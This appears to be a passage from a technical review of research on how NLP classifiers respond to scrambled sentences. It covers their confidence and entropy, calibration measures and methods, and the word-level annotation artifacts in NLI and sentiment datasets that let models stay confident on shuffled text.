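Models can fail to reject scrambled sentences even when they have a label for doing so. Pham and colleagues treat the negative labels of the other paired tasks as a way to reject scrambled input, since nothing entails or paraphrases a meaningless sentence. A model that always used this option would keep only half of its labels after scrambling, as on CoLA, but the models kept 89% on QNLI and 76% even on RTE. They had presumably seen few or no training examples labeled negative because of bad word order.

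### Why the older networks might have higher entropy

In the comparison by Sinha and colleagues, the older networks not only had different designs from the transformers but were also less accurate. The accuracy gap was larger on the SNLI test set than on MNLI. On SNLI pairs in normal order, the older networks were right 50% to 56% of the time and the transformers 74% to 89%.

A classifier that often makes mistakes on its training task tends to learn less extreme probabilities. If each model's confidence in every output equaled its accuracy on normal MNLI pairs, RoBERTa (90.6% accurate) would have an entropy of 0.31 to 0.38 nats and InferSent (65.8%) 0.64 to 0.88 nats, depending on how the rest of the probability is divided. InferSent would then have about twice RoBERTa's entropy even on unscrambled sentences.

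InferSent is fairly close to a bag-of-words model, whose entropy doesn't change under scrambling. Its higher entropy on scrambled text may therefore reflect the uncertainty it already has on normal text. Without the entropies for normal pairs, we can't tell whether the older networks responded to the scrambling at all.

Accuracy doesn't justify the transformers' confidence, though. On scrambled MNLI text, RoBERTa is hardly more accurate than InferSent, so it should be about as unsure. The older networks are therefore probably less overconfident, but this could be because their usual level of confidence happens to be closer to their accuracy on scrambled text.

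Accuracy doesn't seem to be the only factor, since DistilBERT's entropy was close to RoBERTa's despite its lower accuracy. But both models are pre-trained transformers, so comparing them can't separate the effects of architecture and pre-training.

### Recurrent and convolutional networks in other experiments

Gupta and colleagues included two versions of ESIM, a recurrent NLI model that also compares the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis. One version used fixed word vectors, and the other used ELMo, a recurrent language model with pre-training. Averaged over four changes to word order, agreement on MNLI was 74% for the version with fixed vectors and 76% for the version with ELMo. The nine transformers in the same test were between 79% and 83%. (One of the four changes replaced the hypothesis with an alphabetically sorted copy of the premise, and counted "entailment" as agreement.)

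The recurrent models were slightly more sensitive to word order than the transformers, but they still kept about three quarters of their labels. When the experimenters removed or replaced words instead of reordering them, ESIM kept its labels more often than any transformer. The accompanying confidence figures cover only BERT and RoBERTa, so they don't show whether ESIM was less confident.

A direct comparison of confidence suggests a different conclusion from the 2021 entropy plots. *ShufText* (Taware, Varat and colleagues, 2021) trained four networks on film reviews (SST-2) and on questions sorted into six types, such as those about people or places (TREC-6). It then shuffled the test sentences that each network had labelled correctly. ULMFiT, in the table below, is a recurrent network pre-trained as a language model.

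| Network | Pre-trained | Same label, SST-2 (%) | Same label, TREC-6 (%) | Confidence after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | No | 93.3 | 85.8 | Almost unchanged |
| LSTM | No | 92.2 | 94.2 | Almost unchanged |
| ULMFiT | Yes | 83.4 | 71.2 | Much lower median, wider spread |
| BERT-large | Yes | 83.0 | 66.5 | Slightly wider spread |

The networks without pre-training, one recurrent and one convolutional, barely reacted to the shuffling, while the two pre-trained networks changed their labels more often. For both kinds of network, the median confidence on shuffled sentences was above 0.85 in most cases.

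In this experiment, sensitivity to word order is associated more with pre-training than with architecture. ULMFiT is recurrent, like the LSTM, but its rates of label change are much closer to BERT's. ULMFiT lost more confidence than BERT, a pre-trained transformer, which agrees with the pattern Sinha and colleagues describe. However, BERT's confidence changed more than the LSTM's.

The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A film review often contains a word, such as "thrilling", that is enough to determine the label, so the simple networks can be accurate and confident without using word order. They were right on about 80% of the reviews, compared with 63% to 66% for the older networks on MNLI. NLI requires comparing two sentences, which the older networks do less well, and that may be why they are unsure.

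An experiment from before BERT shows that a recurrent NLI model can be very confident about nonsense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested BiMPM, a recurrent model with 85.7% accuracy on SNLI. They removed words from the hypothesis, starting with those that mattered least to the model, for as long as the predicted label stayed the same. On average, only 1.5 words were left, and BiMPM's confidence had fallen only slightly.

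In one example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis says that two men are dancing there. BiMPM correctly predicted contradiction with a probability of 0.98. When the hypothesis was cut to the single word "dancing", the model still predicted contradiction, with a probability of 0.71. When people judged the shortened pairs, their accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on entailment pairs, but only from 76% to 61% on contradictions.

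This procedure searches for deletions that preserve the label, so it finds worse cases than random shuffling would. Its results are still evidence against the idea that recurrence prevents overconfidence. BiMPM had been trained on SNLI and was about as accurate there as the best transformers that Sinha and colleagues tested, whereas their own recurrent networks classified only 55% to 56% of SNLI pairs correctly. A recurrent network that has learned its task well can apparently also be highly confident on broken input.

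### Relative confidence on unfamiliar text

A model could be highly confident on all input and still be a little less confident on strange input. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) looks for this difference in eleven text classifiers, including bag-of-words models, LSTMs, convolutional networks, DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa. The experimenters gave sentiment classifiers text from unrelated datasets, such as newsgroup posts, and tried to detect it by the classifiers' lower confidence. This consistently worked best with the pretrained transformers.

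One of the measures, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen film review gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unrelated text. Random guessing scores 50%. Only the ranking counts, so a classifier that gave every review 0.99 and every unrelated text 0.98 would score 100%. An older network with an average confidence of 0.70 could score 50% if it gave both kinds of text the same confidence.

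The transformers' advantage here is therefore compatible with their low entropy on scrambled sentences. But it weakens the suggestion that worse models handle strange input better, because an older network's higher entropy does little to help detect such input if its entropy on normal text is just as high. However, a classifier could detect the unfamiliar words in the unrelated texts, which were otherwise ordinary writing, and still miss the unfamiliar order of familiar words in a scrambled sentence.

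### Separating architecture from pre-training

The closest thing to a matched test is *Local Structure Matters Most*, by Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021). They compared pre-trained transformers with a BiLSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer with RoBERTa-base's design but no pre-training. They trained each model on normal text, then tested it on about 50 versions of the GLUE data. They moved whole words or phrases in some versions and swapped characters or pieces of words in others.

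The transformer without pre-training behaved much like a bag-of-words model. Its score had very little to do with how far the characters had moved. Clouâtre and colleagues also trained and tested it with its position vectors fixed at zero, which removes all information about order. Its scores changed by only about two points, up or down, at every level of scrambling. The same change lowered the pre-trained transformer's scores considerably. The researchers suggest that a single task contains too little data for a transformer to learn what the position vectors mean.

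A transformer that ignores position should be nearly as confident about a scrambled pair as about the original. Attention alone would not produce a special response to scrambled text. As with the older networks, the transformer's confidence would come from what it had learned on normal sentences. This remains a prediction, because Clouâtre and colleagues measured task scores and not probabilities.

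Later work still compares models by how well they keep their answers on scrambled sentences. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, tested both BERT-based models and simpler attention models over word vectors, but they aimed to make the models more sensitive to word order. None of these studies measures entropy on scrambled NLI pairs for a recurrent network and a transformer with the same pre-training and similar accuracy. Without that comparison, the older networks' weaker grasp of NLI could explain their higher entropy in 2021 at least as well as their architecture could.

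## What calibration error measures, and what it cannot measure on scrambled text

On ordinary text, researchers measure calibration by comparing a classifier's confidence with how often its predictions match the gold labels. A scrambled sentence arguably has no correct label, so any measurement depends on which answers researchers count as correct. For the same RoBERTa outputs on shuffled hypotheses, the excess confidence is about 15, 24 or 62 percentage points under three reasonable definitions of a correct answer.

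### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence. Of all predictions made with confidence 0.8, for instance, 80% should be right. Few predictions in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) groups them into bins and compares averages:

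ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions and |Bₘ| the number in bin m, while acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
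| Above 0.9 | 70 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.086, or 8.6 points.

Over all 100 predictions, average confidence is 0.896 and accuracy is 0.83, a difference of 6.6 points. This is smaller than the three-bin ECE because underconfidence in the first bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two. With a single bin, the same classifier's ECE would be 6.6 points. The ECE is never smaller than the overall difference between average confidence and accuracy, and the two are equal if every bin errs in the same direction.

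*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that grade text, treats ECE as a secondary measure, partly because ECE depends on the bins and partly because a useless classifier can have a low ECE. For example, if three labels are equally common, a classifier that gives each label a probability of one third for every input has an ECE of zero.

### What counts as right for a scrambled sentence

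The definition of calibration requires a true label Y. Gupta and colleagues define invalid input as input that has no true label, so by their definition a shuffled hypothesis has no expected calibration error (ECE). Computing an ECE for it requires taking Y from another source.

One option is to keep the gold label of the original pair as the correct answer, which assumes it is reasonable to expect the classifier to recover that label from scrambled text. A second is to use the classifier's own prediction for the unscrambled pair, which gives the agreement score from the previous section. This needs no human labels, but it treats the earlier prediction as correct. A third is to treat every label as equally likely to be correct, which assumes that words without their order contain no evidence about the label.

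The RoBERTa-base model of Gupta and colleagues had an average confidence of 98.3% and an accuracy of 87.3% on MNLI text in normal order, a gap of 11.0 points. They report an ECE of 0.11, which matches that gap, so the model must have been overconfident in practically every bin.

On shuffled hypotheses, the model's confidence was 94.9% and its agreement with its earlier predictions was 79.4%, a gap of 15.5 points. This gap is not an ECE, so it does not show that shuffling raised the calibration error from 11 points to 15.5. It treats the earlier predictions as correct, but 12.7% of them were wrong. Repeating one of those mistakes on the shuffled text counts as a success, and switching to the gold label counts as a failure.

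The two measures can differ widely for a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. Suppose its accuracy against the gold labels and its average confidence are both 65%. Scrambling the words changes neither number, so they still match. But its predictions on the original and scrambled sentences agree 100% of the time, so its confidence would appear to be 35 points too low when compared with agreement.

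The published figures leave a wide range for RoBERTa's accuracy against the gold labels on shuffled text. If the model repeated all its mistakes, accuracy would be 79.4 − 12.7 = 66.7%. If it corrected all of them, accuracy would be 79.4 + 12.7 = 92.1%. A middle estimate assumes that shuffling changes right and wrong predictions equally often, and that half of the changed wrong predictions land on the gold label:

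0.873 × 0.794 + 0.127 × 0.206 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71

With labels chosen at random, any classifier is right a third of the time on average. Its confidence in the most likely of the three labels can't fall below a third, so no bin is underconfident on average, and the ECE is the average confidence minus 33.3%.

| Label that counts as right | Share of predictions that match (%) | Excess confidence (points) |
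|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier prediction | 79.4 | 15.5 |
| Gold label of the original pair (estimate) | about 71 | about 24 |
| A label chosen at random | 33.3 | 61.6 |

RoBERTa is overconfident by all three standards, but what it should have output instead depends on the standard. The Brier score, another common measure, is the squared difference between the output distribution and the correct answer, summed over the labels. It needs no bins, and lower is better. The table gives the expected Brier score for three fixed outputs, both if the top label matches the gold label 71% of the time and if the correct label is random.

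| Output | Brier score, gold label | Brier score, random label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| (0.71, 0.145, 0.145) | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An even split, the "ambivalent" output that Sinha and colleagues recommend, scores best of the three outputs if the label is random. If the gold label still counts, it scores worst, behind even the overconfident output. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so in that second case the overconfident output and the even split score almost the same, at 1.11 and 1.10.

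### Letting people decide

Gold labels aren't fully reliable even for normal sentences, because annotators disagree. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used ChaosNLI, a collection of ambiguous SNLI and MNLI pairs with 100 human judgements each. They computed the ECE against labels drawn at random from those judgements instead of the majority label. A RoBERTa-large model trained on MNLI had an ECE of 27.8 points. Adjusting its confidence to fit the majority labels reduced this to 10.6, and adjusting it to fit the full set of judgements reduced it to 3.2.

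Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern for DistilBERT and two sizes of BERT. Adjusting each model using majority labels left it too confident to match the votes well. These pairs are unusually ambiguous, so the errors on typical NLI data should be smaller. Still, models count as well calibrated on normal text partly because a divided vote is treated as a certain answer.

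The same approach could provide target probabilities for scrambled text. Many people would label each scrambled pair, and the classifier's probability for each label should match the share of people who chose it. This assumes that the classifier should not use evidence that people miss in the words.

Gupta and colleagues collected a small amount of data of this kind by asking crowd workers to reconstruct 450 altered NLI examples as well as they could and then choose a label. The majority answer of three workers was correct for 35% of these examples, compared with 77% for unaltered ones. An accuracy near one third doesn't imply that the votes were evenly spread, because workers who all answered "neutral" would have scored about the same. The examples also came from nine kinds of alteration, some of which deleted or replaced words, so the 35% doesn't measure how well people cope with shuffling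 alone.

### Better calibrated and more confident

Desai and Durrett seem to contradict the finding that transformers are the more overconfident models. They trained classifiers on SNLI and tested them on SNLI and MNLI. ESIM is the version without pre-training of the recurrent model from the previous section.

| Model | Accuracy, SNLI (%) | ECE, SNLI (points) | Accuracy, MNLI (%) | ECE, MNLI (points) |
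|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.3 | 1.3 | 60.9 | 12.8 |
| BERT | 90.0 | 2.5 | 73.5 | 7.0 |
| RoBERTa | 91.2 | 1.9 | 78.8 | 3.6 |

On familiar text, all three models were well calibrated, and ESIM was slightly better than the other two. But on MNLI, ESIM's calibration error was 3.5 times RoBERTa's.

However, RoBERTa was more confident than ESIM on MNLI. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so RoBERTa's was at least 78.8 − 3.6 = 75.2%, and ESIM's was at most 60.9 + 12.8 = 73.7%. RoBERTa was still better calibrated because it was right much more often.

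Scrambling removes most of that advantage. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, RoBERTa-large and the recurrent InferSent were about equally accurate on scrambled MNLI text. Suppose RoBERTa and ESIM kept average confidences of 79% and 73% on scrambled text while the accuracy of both fell to 60%. RoBERTa would then be overconfident by 19 points and ESIM by 13, which reverses their order. A model's calibration on natural text from a new source therefore doesn't predict its calibration on scrambled text. Much of the knowledge that justifies RoBERTa's confidence on the natural text no longer helps when the text is scrambled.

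Calibration also varies between versions of the same model. The RoBERTa-base model that Gupta and colleagues trained on SNLI was 90.9% accurate, about the same as the one in the table. But its average confidence was 98.4%, so its ECE was at least 7.5 points, compared with 1.9 for Desai and Durrett's model. Differences in fine-tuning probably caused this gap, so some of the extreme confidence that Gupta and colleagues measured on shuffled text may come from their training settings rather than from RoBERTa in general.

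Later results also show that pre-training doesn't guarantee good calibration on a new source. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) trained five kinds of transformer on MNLI and found that all five were less well calibrated on SNLI than on MNLI. The larger version of each model tended to have a lower ECE than the smaller one on SNLI, but a slightly higher ECE on MNLI. In *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026), a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on MNLI with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, had an ECE of 10.2 points when tested on SNLI. A Bayesian variant of LoRA, which averages over several plausible settings of those weights, reduced it to 5.3.

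### Low confidence as a warning sign

A badly calibrated classifier can still help detect unfamiliar text if its confidence is lower on that text than on normal text. Besides AUROC, from the previous section, one measure of this is the false alarm rate at 95% recall. The experimenter sets a confidence threshold that 95% of the unfamiliar texts fall below, then calculates the percentage of normal texts that also fall below it. Random guessing gives 95%, and a perfect detector gives 0%.

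*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* reports that film-review classifiers without pre-training had false alarm rates of nearly 100% when they had to tell newsgroup posts from film reviews. They were often more confident about the posts than about the reviews. The pre-trained transformers always did better than chance, but their confidence didn't cleanly separate film reviews from other text. RoBERTa gave many unrelated sentences from a translation dataset the same high confidence as film reviews.

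For NLI, detection by confidence worked less well. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with five training losses and tried to detect SNLI pairs by the models' lower confidence on them. The false alarm rates were relatively high. They suggest this was probably because the models also predicted well on SNLI. If so, the poor detection was a sign of good calibration, since a model that is right about a new kind of text should be confident about it.

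On scrambled text, the aim of catching broken input can conflict with the aim of predicting the gold label. Catching broken input requires low confidence on every scrambled pair, but if the gold label still counts as correct, confidence should be high on pairs whose words make that label easy to guess.

### Temperature scaling, label smoothing and focal loss

Gupta and colleagues tested whether three standard calibration methods would improve RoBERTa's response to invalid input.

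**Temperature scaling** adjusts a trained classifier by dividing its logits by a temperature T, as in the first section. It uses the T that makes the correct labels of a separate validation set most probable. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective. For one image classifier with 100 labels, it reduced the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

**Label smoothing** changes the training targets, for example from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.93, 0.03, 0.03), by mixing 90% of the gold label with 10% of an even split across the three classes. A classifier that matches these targets has a confidence of about 0.93 on its training data, and higher confidence would increase the loss.

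**Focal loss** keeps the original targets but gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. If p is the probability of the gold label, the loss is −(1 − p)^γ ln p, which is ordinary cross-entropy when γ = 0. Gupta and colleagues used γ = 2. Under cross-entropy, an example with p = 0.5 has a loss about seven times as large as one with p = 0.9. Under focal loss with γ = 2, it is about 160 times as large, so making a confident prediction more confident reduces the loss very little.

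The table shows their results on MNLI. The last column averages four changes to word order, including the shuffling.

| Method | Accuracy, normal text (%) | ECE, normal text | Agreement, altered word order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 0.11 | 82.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 87.3 | 0.09 | 81.5 |
| Label smoothing | 86.9 | 0.06 | 81.9 |
| Focal loss | 87.0 | 0.05 | 80.4 |

All three methods improved calibration on normal text, but agreement hardly changed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that calibration "does not improve model's response to invalid inputs".

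Agreement can't support that conclusion for temperature scaling, because a temperature never changes the predicted label and so can't change agreement. The drop from 82.4% to 81.5% must come from another difference between the two evaluations, such as a new set of random shuffles. Label smoothing and focal loss can change predictions because they involve new training, but their purpose is also to correct confidence. The relevant test for all three is how confident the classifier is on scrambled text afterwards.

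For temperature scaling, this is easy to estimate. The fitted temperature was 3.21. Take (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) as a typical output for a shuffled hypothesis. The top label is 38 times as probable as each of the others, and scaling reduces this ratio to

38^(1/3.21) ≈ 3.1

The new confidence is 3.1 / (3.1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.61, and the entropy rises from 0.23 to 0.94 nats, not far below the maximum of 1.10. Temperature scaling therefore changes the probabilities for scrambled text a great deal.

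It has a similar effect on valid text. The model's average confidence on normal MNLI pairs is 0.983, and it is right on about 87% of them. For an output of (0.983, 0.0085, 0.0085), confidence falls to about 0.69. These two outputs are only illustrations, because real outputs vary and confidence falls much less for the most extreme ones. For instance, a confidence of 0.9999 becomes 0.92.

A confidence of 0.61 is nearly twice what a random label would justify, but about ten points too low by the gold-label estimate of 71%. No temperature can make the model unsure only about scrambled text. Lowering the shuffled example's confidence to 0.34 would take a temperature of about 120, which would also lower the normal example's confidence to 0.34.

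Temperature scaling can also make a classifier underconfident on normal text. On the film reviews of SST-2, it raised the ECE from 0.05 to 0.24. The classifier labeled 94% of the reviews correctly. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the error rate, which was 0.06 here, so at least 0.18 of the 0.24 must have come from underconfidence.

Label smoothing has a similar limitation, since it applies the same softened target to every training pair and none of those pairs is scrambled. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, it helped most on very hard test data. They trained RoBERTa to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options, then tested it on HellaSWAG, whose wrong options were selected to fool such models. RoBERTa's accuracy on HellaSWAG was about 42%. Label smoothing reduced the ECE from 11.9 points to 2.1, while temperature scaling only reduced it to 11.2.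 On SNLI, where RoBERTa's confidence had been about right, label smoothing raised the ECE from 1.9 to 6.4.

### Calibrating for one kind of data and testing on another

Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test sets come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted to normal text will be right for other text only if the classifier is similarly overconfident on both. For Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa, the best temperature was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, so the value fitted on SNLI still reduced the ECE on MNLI from 3.6 to 1.5 points. On HellaSWAG the best temperature was 2.77, but the one fitted on the original task was 1.10, which explains why scaling did so little there.

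More recent experiments on images show the same failure under severe changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers on images with artificial clouds. In one case, a temperature fitted to clear images left the ECE on cloudy ones at 0.40. A different output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it raised the ECE on clear images from about 0.036 to 0.108.

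Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared many calibration methods on eight image tasks, with changes such as a new hospital scanner or a new region. Adding a few unrelated texture images to the validation data gave the best calibration on the changed test sets, except with ensembles of models. It often made calibration worse on data like the training data, as one would expect if a single correction has to work for both kinds of data. The equivalent for NLI would be to add some scrambled pairs when fitting the temperature, but that would first require deciding the right output for those pairs.

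Another approach gives more weight to the validation examples that most resemble the new data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* sets out two conditions for this approach when only the inputs have changed. The same input must have the same label probabilities in both settings, and the original data must include examples of every kind of input that occurs in the new data. Scrambled text fails the second condition because ordinary NLI data contain practically no scrambled sentences. The first condition is hard to check without an agreed label for a scrambled pair.

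*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) distinguishes input that merely looks different from input with some of the evidence removed. Scrambling a sentence both makes it look strange and removes the information in its word order. Ortiz gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash multiple-choice questions about videos. With up to 18 frames per video, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.018. With six frames, its median confidence was still 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't indicate when it lacks evidence.

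The median doesn't show all of the change, however. At one confidence threshold, the model answered 63.7% of the questions with the full set of frames and 53.7% with six. In both cases, about 9% of those answers were wrong. With six frames, its confidence had fallen below the threshold on enough questions to keep the error rate steady. Ortiz could check this because each question still had a correct answer with fewer frames.

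## The word cues behind predictions on scrambled text

A classifier can become nearly certain of a label by adding up clues from single words, and the sum is the same whatever order the words are in. This is probably the simplest explanation for confident predictions on scrambled sentences. NLI datasets contain many such clues, and fine-tuned transformers use at least some of them. But even if individual words are enough to solve most of a benchmark, a transformer that does well on it may also use information beyond them.

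### How word cues add up to near-certainty

The hypothesis "The cat is sleeping alone" contains three words that occur mostly in contradictions in the SNLI dataset. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) counted how often words in SNLI's hypotheses occur with each label. Contradictions account for 84% of the occurrences of "cat", 88% of "sleeping" and 90% of "alone". SNLI's photo captions mostly describe activities, so crowd workers could easily contradict them by writing that somebody was asleep.

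Suppose a simple classifier ignores the premise and uses only these three words. It starts with all three logits at zero, and for each word the share that isn't contradiction is split equally between entailment and neutral. "Cat" then makes contradiction 0.84 / 0.08 = 10.5 times as probable as either other label, which adds ln 10.5 ≈ 2.35 to the contradiction logit. "Sleeping" adds 2.69 and "alone" adds 2.89.

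| Words counted | Contradiction logit | Probability of contradiction | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| cat | 2.35 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| cat, sleeping | 5.04 | 0.987 | 0.08 |
| cat, sleeping, alone | 7.93 | 0.9993 | 0.006 |

"Alone cat sleeping The is" gets exactly the same output. Weaker cues can have a similar effect if there are enough of them. If two labels are equally common and the cues are independent, ten words that each occur with one label 60% of the time would together give that label a probability of about 98%.

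Adding the cues in this way is only correct if each word provides independent evidence. If "cat", "sleeping" and "alone" tend to occur in the same hypotheses, the classifier counts some of the evidence more than once. If the three cues are completely redundant, the probability should be about 0.9 instead of 0.9993. Training can correct for this by giving overlapping cues smaller weights, so a classifier that relies on words doesn't have to be overconfident.

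### Cues in the datasets

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) call such patterns annotation artifacts because they come from the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Some may come from an example in SNLI's instructions about two dogs in a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment, and they echo the entailed sentence in that example. Neutral hypotheses often give a purpose or a cause, as the neutral sentence in the example does with "to catch a stick".

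Gururangan and colleagues tested how far these patterns go by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI's matched test set, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues gave the hypotheses to InferSent, which reads words in order, and reached 69.0% on SNLI. Reading the whole hypothesis in order therefore seems to add little to the cues from single words and word pairs.

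Hypothesis length and word overlap with the premise are also cues that survive scrambling. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of the hypotheses that use only words from the premise are entailments.

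However, the strongest single-word cues are rare. Each of the five words most associated with contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. Few hypotheses contain three cues as strong as those in the worked example, so a classifier would usually have to combine many weaker ones.

Not every dataset has cues like these. Poliak and colleagues tested ten, and on six of them their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. In one of the six, FN+, a program created the hypotheses by replacing single words. This often produced ungrammatical sentences, most of which were labelled "not entailed". Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled "not entailed", only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled "entailed". A model trained on FN+ might therefore reject scrambled sentences because it has learned to associate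 ungrammatical hypotheses with "not entailed", another artifact of the dataset.

Language models leave similar cues when they write the data. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. Replacing crowd workers with a language model can therefore make the problem worse.

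### From cues to confidence

Experiments on cues usually measure accuracy, but *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) examines the confidence of a hypothesis-only model. The model's average confidence was 0.84 for hypotheses with contradiction cues such as "not" and "nobody", compared with 0.62 for neutral cues and 0.58 for entailment cues. A second classifier, given only single words and negation, predicted with over 78% accuracy whether the model's confidence would be above 0.70. How good that accuracy is depends on how often the confidence was above 0.70.

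These averages are well below the 94.9% average confidence that Gupta and colleagues measured for RoBERTa on shuffled MNLI hypotheses. RoBERTa also had the premise, but even a bag-of-words classifier given both sentences is only 65% accurate on MNLI. If RoBERTa could use nothing better than these word cues and were well calibrated, its average confidence would be about 65%. The cues can therefore explain why RoBERTa often chooses the gold label for scrambled text, but they don't by themselves justify such high confidence.

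### Which cues trained models use

A word can be associated with a label in the training data without affecting the trained model. Gururangan and colleagues looked for an effect by dividing the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it mislabelled. The recurrent model ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 86.2% and 59.3%.

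The gap suggests that ESIM uses the same cues, although the hard pairs could also be harder for other reasons. On a hard pair, the cues in the hypothesis point to a wrong label, so a model that used only those cues would get nearly all the hard pairs wrong. ESIM must therefore also have used the premise.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested more directly whether a classifier uses a surface pattern. A language model proposed patterns, such as the presence of the word "never", and the researchers kept those reliably associated with a label in MNLI. A language model then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the rewriting significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, the classifier had been using the pattern.

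BERT used nine of the ten patterns by this test, and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa did not depend on the contradiction cues that BERT used, even though both models were trained on the same data. The worked example, which has three contradiction words, may therefore describe BERT better than RoBERTa.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied how a shortcut works inside a model. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. When test reviews contained the name linked to the opposite sentiment, accuracy was 33 points lower than with the original names. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified all of these test reviews.

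Much of the effect came from a few attention heads in the last layers. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. These heads gave the actor's name a high weight and added a vector that directly changed the difference between the two labels' logits. Copying only this part of the calculation from a review with the "negative" name into one with a neutral name reproduced more than half of the drop in accuracy.

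This resembles the addition in the worked example, since a single name shifts the logits largely regardless of the review's content. The rest of each review was in normal order, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heads would work equally well on scrambled text.

### Important words in film reviews

Pham and colleagues studied word cues in shuffled text, using 523 film reviews from SST-2 that a RoBERTa classifier had labelled correctly in each of five random orders. One was "the film's performances are thrilling", which the classifier labelled positive with a probability of 1.00 in normal order and in each of the three shuffled versions they show.

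To find the most important word in each review, they used LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and estimates how much each word contributes to the predicted label's probability. They then looked up that word in a dictionary of positive and negative words. All 174 reviews with a positive top word were positive, and 119 of the 126 with a negative top word were negative.

From these results, Pham and colleagues conclude that a single word can predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2's test sentences. The direct count is 293 of the 523 reviews, or 56%, because the dictionary lacked the most important word in 223 of the others. With a larger dictionary, the count rises to 367, or 70%.

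The near-perfect match between words and labels is less surprising given how the reviews and words were selected. The reviews had all kept the correct label through five shuffles, a criterion that favours reviews with one decisive word. LIME then selected the word that most supported the classifier's prediction, and all the predictions were correct.

In a review, a word like "thrilling" is also evidence of the writer's opinion rather than an artifact of data collection. This may be why Ravuru and Srivastava found no spurious patterns that their sentiment classifiers used. A sentiment classifier that stays confident after shuffling could be making a reasonable inference from the words.

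Pham and colleagues also compared the importance of words before and after shuffling, using 100 examples from each of six tasks. They measured importance with LIME, whose scores run from −1 to 1. The average importance fell by 0.036 on CoLA, the grammar task, and by 0.019 on RTE, an entailment task, but changed by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks. On those four, a word contributed almost as much to the prediction after shuffling as before.

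Again, every example had kept its correct label in five shuffles, so the result provides little evidence about the labels that changed, which made up 11% to 24% on an average shuffle for these tasks other than CoLA. The influence of individual words may have changed much more in those cases.

### Matching words across a pair

When a task has two texts, the classifier can also use words that occur in both. On QNLI, RoBERTa correctly predicted, with a probability of 0.96, that a passage containing "Phillips managed Apollo" answers the scrambled question "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?" The words "Phillips", "Apollo" and "manage" are easy to match in any order.

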